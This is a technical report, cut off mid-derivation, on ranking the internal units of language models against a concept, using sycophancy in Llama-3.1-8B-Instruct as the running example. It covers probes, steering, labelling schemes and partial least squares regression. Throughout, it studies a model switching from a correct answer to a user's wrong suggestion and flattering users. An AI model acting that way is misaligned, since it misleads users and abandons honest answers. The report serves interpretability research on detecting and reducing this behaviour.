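# Locating the units of a language model that track a concept, and testing whether the ranking holds

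## What is being ranked, and what a high rank does and does not mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each token that could come next. To do this, it computes hundreds of thousands of intermediate numbers for every token. Interpretability researchers study how those numbers relate to the model's behaviour. Some try to describe the role of each number, while others start from a human concept and look for the parts of the network that correspond to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls the second approach concept-based interpretability.

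Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, formally state the aim of ranking: given a model, a set of its internal units and a concept, produce a list of the units ordered with respect to the concept. A unit here is any single internal quantity that a researcher can rank. One way to order the units is to fit a partial least squares (PLS) regression, which compresses them into a few weighted sums that covary with the concept, and then score each unit by its contribution to those sums.

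The running example is sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta released in 2024 and that anyone can download and inspect. Given a multiple-choice science question, the model may correctly pick (D), but it may switch to (B) if the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)". *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) calls this sycophantic agreement and distinguishes it from genuine agreement, where the user is right, and from flattery of the user. The paper counts a case only if the model gives the right answer under a neutral prompt, since otherwise the model might not have had the answer to begin with. Which units in the network track this behaviour?

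### How a transformer computes, and where the units sit

Llama, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in this case, and passes that vector through 32 layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds two things to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,

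$$\mathbf{r}^{(i)} = \mathbf{r}^{(i-1)} + \mathbf{a}^{(i)} + \mathbf{m}^{(i)},$$

where $\mathbf{a}^{(i)}$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $\mathbf{m}^{(i)}$ the output of its multilayer perceptron (MLP). The running sum $\mathbf{r}$ is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts it into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Each of the 4,096 entries of $\mathbf{r}$ is a residual-stream coordinate, and a candidate for ranking.

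Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention block has 32 heads. Each head computes a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens and writes the result into the current token's stream. The user's "(B)" can reach the position where the model answers only through these heads. A head's output is a vector, so anyone ranking heads must first reduce it to one number, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on that head alone.

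The MLP works on one token position at a time. It expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336 hidden ones, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{x}) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{m} = W_{\text{down}}\mathbf{h}.$$

An MLP neuron is one entry of $\mathbf{h}$.

Sparse-autoencoder features come from a small network separate from the model. Researchers train this network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild the model's activation vectors from much longer vectors whose entries are mostly zero. Each entry of the longer vector is a feature, and ideally it matches one recognisable concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer this way, and other groups have since published dictionaries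 of features for much larger models.

The word "neuron" means different things in different papers. Sajjad and colleagues use it for a single dimension of any component's output. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, 2026) selects about 3% of "MLP neurons", but the selected indices refer to dimensions of the MLP's input, which has the width of the residual stream. This report calls those dimensions coordinates.

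### Which units have a meaningful basis

Any vector can be written in many bases. A basis is privileged if something about the network makes features more likely to line up with its axes. The basis formed by MLP neurons is privileged because the nonlinearity acts on each entry of $\mathbf{h}$ separately, so rotating $\mathbf{h}$ would change what the network computes.

In theory, the residual stream should have no privileged basis. If you rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model computes the same function, as the LessWrong post *content based privilege transformer residual streams* explains. Any given coordinate should then be no more likely to carry information than a random direction. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that this is false in practice. They tentatively attribute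 the privileged basis to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales updates one dimension at a time. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, they rule out layer normalization and the limited precision of floating-point arithmetic as causes. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, replaced Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent in a 12-million-parameter model, and the privileged basis did not appear. The model is very small, but the result fits the explanation well. A ranking of residual coordinates therefore has some meaning, but it depends on a side effect of training.

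| Unit | Number in Llama-3.1-8B | Is a single axis special? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | 14,336 per layer, 458,752 in all | Yes, because of the nonlinearity |
| Residual-stream coordinate | 4,096 after each layer | Not by design; to some degree in practice |
| Attention head | 32 per layer, 1,024 in all | The head is a real component; the axes inside its output are arbitrary |
| SAE feature | 32,768 per layer in a dictionary eight times as wide as the stream | Yes, as far as the autoencoder succeeds |

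On subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons can match SAE features as units to rank, although most researchers had assumed for some years that neurons were too muddled to be worth ranking. In this task, the model must continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They scored every unit's contribution to the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the $k$ highest-scoring units, replaced all the others with their average values, and measured how much of the difference remained. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output $\mathbf{m}$ as the "neuron" basis. Switching to the hidden activations $\mathbf{h}$ reduced the number of neurons needed by a factor of about 100, and a better scoring method closed the remaining gap to SAE features, so that about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. Results on two Gemma 2 models were similar.

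The number-agreement result makes it reasonable to rank raw neurons, but it does not show that sycophancy is confined to 200 neurons. Number agreement is a narrow grammatical task, tested here with templated sentences. The scores also measured each neuron's effect on the output, whereas a regression on concept labels measures how well the neuron tracks the label.

### Why units and concepts do not match one to one

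Single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and Sharkey and colleagues note that the same is true of attention heads. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions as long as each concept is rarely present.

An example with two units and three concepts shows how. Let concept A push the pair of units in the direction $(1, 0)$, B in the direction $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and C in the direction $(-0.5, -0.87)$, so that the directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present at a time, the network can still tell them apart, because each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with the others, and a nonlinearity can set the negative values to zero. But all three concepts change unit 1, and B is spread over both units. A ranking for B puts unit 2 first and unit 1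 second, and unit 1 alone cannot distinguish B from C because both push it by −0.5.

For sycophancy, a highly ranked neuron may also be active on apologies or on the letter B, and a neuron far down the list may still be part of the pattern. Sajjad and colleagues distinguish focused neurons, which learn a single concept, from group neurons, which represent a concept only in combination with others. A ranked list shows focused neurons well.

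SAEs are an attempt to undo superposition, but they have drawbacks. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. An SAE's features also depend on the text it was trained on. SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had good features for refusing harmful requests, but those trained on general web-style text did not. Sycophancy is also a chat behaviour, so SAEs trained on web-style text could well lack good features for it too.

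### Correlation, prediction and use

Saying that some units "track" sycophancy can mean any of three things. The weakest claim is that one unit's activation correlates with the label. A stronger claim is that a set of units predicts the label on texts that weren't used for fitting. Researchers test this with a probe, a simple and usually linear model trained on the activations. The third, unlike the first two, is a causal claim that the model uses those units, meaning that changing their activations would change its answer.

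Probes can often predict a concept from activations that the model does not use. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-4B to recognise cases where the model drops a correct answer after the user expresses doubt. The best residual-stream probe reached 99.6% accuracy and the best MLP probe 97.3%. They then used each probe's direction to steer the activations away from sycophancy, and measured how often the model's second answer was correct.

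| Where they intervened | Second answer correct, Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 42.6% |
| MLP, probe direction | 39.6% |
| MLP, random direction | 45.1% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 46.9% |
| Selected attention heads, probe direction | 53.6% |

When used for steering, an MLP direction that separates sycophantic from steadfast replies almost perfectly did worse than a random one. Successful steering is good evidence that the model uses a direction, but a failure is harder to interpret. The probe may have found the wrong direction in the right place, or steering may have damaged text generation as a whole, as Genadi and colleagues saw when they steered several MLP layers at once.

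High accuracy can also come from information that is plain in the text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that probes on a reasoning model's activations predict how strongly the model leans towards the user's suggestion, explaining up to 74% of the variance. The probes outperformed a text-only classifier by 15.2% for one Llama-based model. For Falcon-H1R, the text classifier outperformed the probes by 8.7%, so the probe adds little to what the transcript already shows.

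Even among units that the model does use, a high rank does not show what a unit does. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) swapped the output of single heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct between a run with the user's opinion and a run without it. They found two groups of heads that matter, one before layer 17 that brings in the stated opinion and one from layer 17 on that retrieves whichever answer the model will give. Probes can read the sycophantic answer from both groups, so a ranking by label would probably put both near the top. The researchers told the groups apart with a control in which no user gave an opinion and only the letters of two options were swapped. The late heads mattered there too, but the early ones hardly did. Switching off a few of the early heads removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy on plain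 questions only slightly. The late heads would be a poor target because the model needs them to answer any question.

### Why make a list at all

A probe already gives a direction (one weight for every unit), which usually predicts at least as well as a handful of units, so the reason to list individual units is practical.

Ranking narrows 458,752 units to a number that a person can inspect, such as twenty. Arora and colleagues traced how the same Llama model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, identified 257 high-scoring neurons, and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. Across 50 such questions, adjusting just one of them made the model name the state instead of the capital in most cases.

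Saving compute is a weak reason to monitor a short list of units if the monitor reads only one layer, because multiplying 4,096 coordinates by 4,096 weights takes very little compute compared with running the model. A short list saves more when the candidates span all layers, or when they are SAE features that the monitor must compute first.

The third use is targeted editing. O'Brien and colleagues retrained only the weights attached to the 3% of units they had selected in Gemma-2-2B. The share of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language processing research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. Each question had two options, so guessing would also give 50%. Selecting the units with a probe on raw activations instead of SAE features gave similar results (50%, 54% and 86%, respectively), so the gains are hard to attribute to the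 particular ranking.

### What can change a ranking

All of these uses assume that the list would come out roughly the same if someone made it again. Four things can differ between two attempts.

The ranking can change with the texts used to produce it. Chen and colleagues compared the ten early heads with the largest causal effect across different forms of sycophancy. Eight of the ten stayed the same when questions were free-form instead of multiple-choice, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?", although the model's outward behavior was similar. Several of the new heads encode the model's original correct answer and appear to suppress it.

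The *analysis seed* covers the random choices made while studying one fixed model: which texts are sampled, how the researcher splits them, and how the probe is initialized. Repeating an analysis with new seeds takes little compute, and when a paper on an existing model reports results over five seeds, those are normally analysis seeds.

The *training seed* determines the random choices made when the language model itself was trained, such as its initial weights and the order of its data. Repeating the analysis with five seeds gives no evidence about how the training seed affects the ranking. Rankings are also harder to compare across training runs, because shuffling a layer's neurons along with their weights leaves the model's function unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 500 in one run to correspond to neuron 500 in another. Few developers release more than one training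 run of a model, and Sharkey and colleagues list the availability of several training seeds among the properties of an ideal model for interpretability research.

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model, during or after training, and fine-tuned versions count too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, was fine-tuned from a base model that Meta also released. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, so neuron 500 keeps its position and a researcher can compare the two models' lists index by index, although the neuron's role may have shifted. SAE features are harder to compare across checkpoints because applying them throughout a model's training takes extra computation, which is one reason Arora and colleagues prefer plain neurons.

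## Labelling the concept and recording the activations

Ranking units requires an activation matrix $X$, with one row per text and one column per unit, and a concept label $y$, which gives each text a number for how strongly the concept is present. The regression identifies units whose activations follow $y$, so if $y$ measures flattery, the top-ranked units will track flattery, even if the researcher calls them something else.

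### Four ways to label uncertainty

When a model answers a four-option question, the simplest measure of its uncertainty is the entropy of its output,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to option $i$. $H$ is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 1.39 if it has no preference. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.94. Entropy takes only one run of the model, but it works badly for free-form answers, where the model may spread its probability over several phrasings of the same answer.

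Semantic entropy avoids the phrasing problem. The researcher samples several answers, groups the ones that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. If eight of ten samples mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", the semantic entropy is 0.50.

Correctness can also serve as a label. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 32 answers per question and used the share that were correct as a graded label. This measures the model's chance of success rather than its uncertainty, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 32 times scores zero even though its answers all agree.

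The last option is to label how much doubt the model expresses. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth". In practice, a second language model rates each answer. Hedging words are a rough scale, though, because people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, according to studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025).

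These labels can be almost uncorrelated. Ji and colleagues found that the correlation between semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA, all of which are sets of trivia questions. Confident wrong answers explain some of the mismatch. Some of it is an artefact of refusals, because a model that replies "I don't know" every time has low semantic entropy and high verbal uncertainty. Llama declined to answer 43% of the PopQA questions, which may be why the correlation was so low there.

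There is also no standard estimator to use instead. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) ranks 46 estimators by how well they flag unsupported answers. It compares the rankings across four tasks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With the model held fixed, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13.

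A hedging label can still lead to units that control hedging. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) forced 20 verbal-uncertainty features in Qwen3-4B to be active, and a second model then rated the answers as less certain. The effect grew with the strength of the intervention for questions about improbable events, but for probable events it was small and levelled off immediately.

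### Do uncertainty and error have the same features?

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, studied the difference between two of these labels. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 7,021 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and sorted the answers by correctness and by entropy. They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and left out the middle half.

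They then compared each SAE feature's activity on uncertain correct answers and confident correct ones. This holds correctness fixed, so a feature that is more active on the uncertain answers follows uncertainty. They also compared confident wrong answers with confident correct ones, which holds confidence fixed, to find features that follow error. 700 features passed only the uncertainty test, 255 passed only the error test, and 102 passed both, which they call confounded.

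They tested what the features do by suppressing them. At the last token, they encoded the residual stream with the SAE, set the chosen features to zero, decoded the result, and added the difference to the original stream. Encoding and decoding without zeroing anything changed neither accuracy nor entropy. They tested up to five features per layer from each group, one at a time, and kept those whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. Then they suppressed all the features they had kept together on another 7,021 questions.

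Many of the uncertainty features were necessary for answering at all. Suppressing a single one in layer 31 reduced accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. Of the 160 uncertainty features tested, 63 passed the screen, and suppressing those together reduced entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy. Of the 137 error features tested, 68% had a near-zero effect, and the average change in accuracy was −0.03 points.

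Fifty-five of the 102 confounded features passed the screen. Suppressing them raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. Suppressing random features put through the same screen barely changed either number. The researchers repeated the whole procedure on Gemma-2-9B. They also tested the confounded features, without reselecting them, on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and RACE, a reading test.

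| Confounded features found on → tested on | Llama: accuracy (points) | Llama: entropy | Gemma: accuracy (points) | Gemma: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU → new MMLU questions | +1.10 | −0.62 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| MMLU → ARC-Challenge | +0.81 | −0.50 | +0.23 | −0.10 |
| MMLU → RACE | +0.70 | −0.46 | +0.63 | −0.29 |
| RACE → MMLU | +0.75 | −0.25 | +0.16 | −0.04 |

The drop in entropy transfers well for Llama and less well for Gemma. The accuracy gains are small everywhere, and Gemma's gain of 0.20 points on MMLU is 14 questions out of 7,021. Patel and colleagues describe confounded features as detrimental, but this is true only of those that passed the full screen. When they screened on entropy alone, 86 features passed, and suppressing those reduced accuracy by 10.8 points. Even with the full screen, suppression leaves the model's error rate almost unchanged and makes its answers much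 more confident.

The error group is also the least reliable. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead of using the outer quarters, 90% of Llama's confounded features stayed in their group, but only 7.5% of the error features did, and most of the other error features became confounded. The researchers didn't correct for testing thousands of features, so some of the 255 may be chance findings, which would also explain why suppressing them has no effect.

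Labelling by correctness and labelling by entropy should therefore produce different lists of features. The confounded features predict correctness best. A classifier using three of them, all from layer 18, reached an AUROC of 0.79, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time. Answering only the 53% of questions that the classifier rated safest raised accuracy from 62% to 81%. Output entropy did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.81, so the three features are useful mainly because they are available halfway through the network.

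Teplica and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They disrupted or switched off parts of eight models and found that accuracy and a probe's predicted confidence mostly responded to the same interventions. They conclude that uncertainty and factual recall happen in the same parts of the model. The two results are compatible, since a layer contains thousands of features and can hold some for uncertainty and others for factual recall. The probe had also learned to predict correctness, so it isn't surprising that its output moved with accuracy.

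### Three ways to label sycophancy

For sycophantic agreement, the label is 1 if the model repeats the user's wrong claim although it knows the right answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* counts the model as knowing the answer if, when the question is asked neutrally, the right answer is at least 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up and comes up in at least 80% of 50 samples. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) marks every user claim as valid or not, so that agreeing with a correct user doesn't count against the model.

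A label based on pushback records whether the model changes its answer after the user objects. It should cover only cases where the first answer was right, because otherwise the change may be a correction. In SYCON-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, graded versions of this label record the turn at which the model first stops challenging a false assumption and the number of times it reverses its position. Agreement and pushback labels would probably produce different rankings, since Chen and colleagues found partly different heads involved in the two cases.

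Flattery is harder to label because there is no right answer to compare it with. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* avoids this problem by presenting the user as a mathematics professor who asks for 18 − 12, so that any praise for the question is excessive. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) is a questionnaire that its developers validated on 877 people. It gives separate scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Excitement was associated with favourable impressions of the model and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones, so adding the two scores together would hide this difference.

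The internal evidence also favours separate labels. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compares the directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in Qwen3-30B by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The cosine between the two agreement directions falls from about 0.99 in early layers to 0.07 by layer 25. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stays below 0.2 in all layers. But the answer is false in sycophantic agreement and true in genuine agreement, so the direction that separates them may partly track falsehood. The paper leaves the relation to honesty open.

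### Grading sycophancy in levels

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes/no label with seven ordered levels. Their prompts describe a person and then ask that person's question. In one, a liberal politician from Seattle asks whether offensive speech is a major problem. The model first wrote a neutral reply, level 0. It then rewrote the reply three times to be more sycophantic and, starting again from level 0, three times to be less so. The 25 prompts gave 175 replies, which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored.

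| Level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score (−10 to 10) | −9.2 | −8.5 | −5.8 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Overt flattery (0 to 4) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Conformity to the user's beliefs (0 to 4) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Length in tokens | 351 | 396 | 412 | 454 | 431 | 394 | 370 |

From the 65,536 features of an SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they kept those whose average activation never fell as the level went from 0 to +3, or never fell as it went from 0 to −3. This test is lenient, since four averages in random order would pass it one time in 24, but these graded features generalised better than contrastive features, which were chosen by comparing only two kinds of reply. A classifier that sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting reached at least 98.3% on three new topics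 with the graded features, and between 88.3% and 96.7% with the contrastive ones. Setting the graded features to zero also reduced sycophancy about as much as the best system prompt did, and more than setting the contrastive features to zero.

The features mostly track flattery. Their total activation correlates at 0.75 with overt flattery and at 0.03 with conformity to the user's beliefs, which is no better than random features. Bohacek and colleagues conclude that the features track sycophancy itself and not surface confounds. That may be right if sycophancy means flattery, but the features would do little to explain why Llama switches from (D) to (B).

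Graded labels suit regression because they include the cases between the extremes. Suppose unit P has average activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3 at four levels of a concept, while unit Q has 0, 0, 0 and 3. If the researcher collects only the lowest and highest levels, the two units look identical. With all four levels, P correlates perfectly with the label, while Q correlates at 0.77 because it responds only at the highest level and misses milder cases.

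However, the numbers should reflect real distances. A regression on the level number treats every step as equal, but in the table above the sycophancy score rises by almost 12 points between −1 and 0 and hardly changes after +1. One way to handle this would be to use the scores themselves as $y$.

### Matched pairs and what they leave uncontrolled

A matched pair consists of two texts that differ only in the thing under study. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) applies this idea to chatbots that had identical instructions on tone, formatting and style, and differed only in how they treated the user's views. For a science question, the natural set is one version in which the user suggests a wrong option, one in which the user suggests the right one, and one with no suggestion.

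It's safer to fit the regression only on texts with a wrong suggestion, where the model sometimes gives in and sometimes doesn't. If the regression compares them with texts that have no suggestion, every sycophantic text contains a user opinion and none of the others do, so units that merely detect an opinion will rank near the top. The other versions serve as controls. A unit that is just as active when the user is right probably isn't specific to sycophancy.

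Topic can again be confounded with the label, because the model may give in more often on subjects it knows less well. Using several wrong suggestions for each question helps, since the same question can then have both high and low labels. The researcher can also subtract each question's average label, which leaves only the variation within questions. O'Brien and colleagues' edit reduced sycophancy on two topics but increased it on a third, so one topic isn't enough.

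Reply length alone can be a strong predictor. In one of the tasks that Agnimo and colleagues studied, Llama-2-13B produced unsupported statements in 27% of its shortest replies and 85% of its longest. Token count detected unsupported statements with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the 46 estimators. Among replies of similar length, its AUROC was close to chance (0.54 to 0.57). A length-only baseline and a comparison within length bands are both easy to run.

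### Which token and which layer

A text has a separate activation vector at every token, but the table has only one row per text. The researcher must either use the vector from one token or pool the vectors, for instance by taking the average or the maximum over tokens. Averaging suits a property of the whole reply, such as its tone, but dilutes anything that appears only briefly. The maximum tends to rise with length, because a longer text has more tokens at which a high value could occur.

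A small shift in the recording position can greatly change a probe's performance. At layer 30 of Llama-3.3-70B, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* reports an AUROC of 0.97 for arithmetic at the last token of the reply, 0.96 one token earlier and 0.68 two tokens earlier. Probes also succeed most easily at the last token of the reply, because the model has already written its answer and the probe may be detecting that answer. Explaining why the model gives in, or preventing it, requires activations from before the answer. Ji and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the question for this purpose, and could already separate questions the model would answer with hedging from those it would answer without it.

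Probe accuracy alone is a poor guide to which layer to use. Bohacek and colleagues probed 11 layers between 5 and 29, and accuracy was between 94.5% and 97.3% in all of them. In each layer, about a third of the residual coordinates rose or fell steadily across the seven levels, but the average correlation of a single coordinate with the level was only about 0.19.

Other evidence points to the middle of the network. Early layers do not yet separate sycophantic from genuine agreement, and Ji and colleagues found that the directions they extracted from different datasets agree best from the middle layers onwards. If the label comes from the model's output probabilities, units in the last layers will follow it whether or not they have anything to do with the concept, because they help to set those probabilities directly. This may partly explain why Patel and colleagues saw their largest differences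 for entropy near the end of the network.

### Standardising the units and splitting the texts

Partial least squares looks for covariance with the label, and covariance depends on scale. If two units correlate equally well with sycophancy but one has values ten times as large, it gets ten times the weight. Scales also differ between models: Ji and colleagues attribute the weak effect of steering on Qwen2.5 to its larger activations. The usual remedy is to subtract each unit's mean and divide by its standard deviation,

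$$z_{ij} = \frac{x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j}{s_j},$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of unit $j$ on text $i$. All units then start level. The drawback is that this inflates units that are almost always silent. An SAE feature that is active on three texts out of a thousand has a tiny $s_j$, so those three texts get enormous values. It's best to remove such features first, for example all those active on fewer than 1% of the texts.

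The researcher should compute $\bar{x}_j$ and $s_j$ from the training texts only and apply them unchanged to the test texts. All versions of a question must go in the same set. If one paraphrase is in the training set and another in the test set, a probe can succeed by recognising the question. Agnimo and colleagues kept all replies to a query on the same side of the split. This grouping matters even more for rewritten data, where 175 replies may come from 25 prompts. The amount of independent evidence depends more on the number of questions than on the number of texts.

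### A specification for the sycophancy example

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the question whose answer is (D), the label can measure how far the user's suggestion moves the model towards the suggested option:

$$y = \log\frac{p_{\text{claim}}(\text{B})}{p_{\text{claim}}(\text{D})} - \log\frac{p_{\text{neutral}}(\text{B})}{p_{\text{neutral}}(\text{D})}.$$

For example, the model might assign probabilities of 0.80 to (D) and 0.10 to (B) under the neutral prompt, and 0.30 to (D) and 0.60 to (B) after the user suggests (B). Then $y = 0.69 + 2.08 = 2.77$. This label is graded, can be computed without a judge, and is unaffected by flattery. A yes/no label for whether the model chose (B) serves as a check.

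The counts below are reasonable choices for this example and don't come from a published study. Suppose 1,200 questions pass the knowledge filter. Each question gets two wrong suggestions, and each suggestion gets a tentative and a firm wording.

| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Texts per question | 4 with a wrong suggestion, 1 with the right one, 1 neutral |
| Texts in all | 7,200, of which 4,800 (the wrong suggestions) enter the regression |
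| Balance | Right and suggested options spread evenly over the letters A to D; subjects spread evenly over the splits |
| Token | The last one before the model's answer |
| Units | MLP neurons in layers 9 to 24: 16 × 14,336 = 229,376 |
| Split by question | 720 training, 240 validation, 240 test |
| Regression texts in each split | 2,880, 960 and 960 |
| Scaling | Mean and standard deviation from the 2,880 training texts |

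The firm wording will probably make the model give in more often, so units that detect firm wording may rank highly. The researcher can rule this out by checking that a top unit also tracks the label among the tentative texts alone. A pilot with about 100 questions is also worthwhile, because the label may barely vary. On the simple problems in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Qwen3-30B almost never gave in to a wrong claim, but on a harder set about common misconceptions it accepted the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies.

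The training table then has about 80 columns for every row, and its 2,880 rows come from only 720 questions.

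## Fitting partial least squares to the activations

With 229,376 neurons and 2,880 training texts, ordinary least squares has no unique solution. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the training labels exactly, and this would be true even if the labels were random. PLS avoids this problem by regressing the label on a few weighted sums of the neurons' activations, called components.

### The algorithm for one label

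Let $\mathbf{X}$ be the standardised activation matrix and $\mathbf{y}$ the label minus its training mean. PLS first looks for the weighted sum $\mathbf{t} = \mathbf{X}\mathbf{w}$ that covaries most with $\mathbf{y}$. The weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ must have length 1, because otherwise larger weights would raise the covariance without limit. Up to a constant, the covariance is

$$\mathbf{t}^\top\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{w}^\top(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}).$$

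This is the dot product of $\mathbf{w}$ with the fixed vector $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$, so it is largest when the two point in the same direction. Each neuron's weight is therefore proportional to its covariance with the label.

PLS then removes whatever $\mathbf{t}$ explains and repeats the step on the remainder. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, write out the standard recurrence, which is known as NIPALS. It starts from $\mathbf{X}_0 = \mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{y}_0 = \mathbf{y}$, and round $k$ computes

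$$\mathbf{w}_k = \frac{\mathbf{X}_{k-1}^\top\mathbf{y}_{k-1}}{\|\mathbf{X}_{k-1}^\top\mathbf{y}_{k-1}\|}, \qquad \mathbf{t}_k = \mathbf{X}_{k-1}\mathbf{w}_k,$$

$$\mathbf{p}_k = \frac{\mathbf{X}_{k-1}^\top\mathbf{t}_k}{\|\mathbf{t}_k\|^2}, \qquad q_k = \frac{\mathbf{y}_{k-1}^\top\mathbf{t}_k}{\|\mathbf{t}_k\|^2},$$

$$\mathbf{y}_k = \mathbf{y}_{k-1} - q_k\mathbf{t}_k, \qquad \mathbf{x}_{j,k} = \mathbf{x}_{j,k-1} - p_{jk}\,\mathbf{t}_k \ \text{ for every neuron } j,$$

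where $\mathbf{x}_{j,k}$ is neuron $j$'s column in $\mathbf{X}_k$ and $p_{jk}$ is its entry in $\mathbf{p}_k$.

The vector $\mathbf{t}_k$ holds one score per text. The number $q_k$ is the slope from regressing the label on that score, and $\mathbf{p}_k$ holds the corresponding slope for every neuron. The last line of formulas, called deflation, subtracts the part of the activations and the label that the score accounts for. This makes the scores uncorrelated with each other, so the shares of label variance they explain add up, a property that VIP scores rely on.

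After $K$ rounds, the procedure reduces to one coefficient per neuron, $\boldsymbol{\beta} = \mathbf{W}(\mathbf{P}^\top\mathbf{W})^{-1}\mathbf{q}$, where $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{P}$ have the vectors $\mathbf{w}_k$ and $\mathbf{p}_k$ as columns. To predict the label of a new text, the researcher multiplies its standardised activations by $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ and adds the mean label. The sycophancy table has about 661 million entries, which take up 2.6 GB at 32-bit precision, and computing each component takes only a few passes over them.

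With a single label, the recurrence has no random step, starting guess or search, so the same table always gives the same components. A neural-network probe starts from random weights, so training it again can give a different result. For PLS, the analysis seed affects only which texts are chosen and how the researcher splits them, including any splits used to choose $K$. Five seeds on one fixed training table would give five identical rankings, so their agreement would not be evidence of stability.

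### With a yes/no label, the first component is a difference of means

Suppose $y$ is 1 for the $n_1$ texts where Llama gives in to the user and 0 for the $n_0$ texts where it doesn't. The mean of $y$ is $n_1/n$, so centring turns each 1 into $n_0/n$ and each 0 into $-n_1/n$. If $\bar{x}_{1j}$ and $\bar{x}_{0j}$ are neuron $j$'s average activations on the two groups, its entry in $\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{y}$ is

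$$n_1\bar{x}_{1j}\cdot\frac{n_0}{n} - n_0\bar{x}_{0j}\cdot\frac{n_1}{n} = \frac{n_0 n_1}{n}\,(\bar{x}_{1j} - \bar{x}_{0j}).$$

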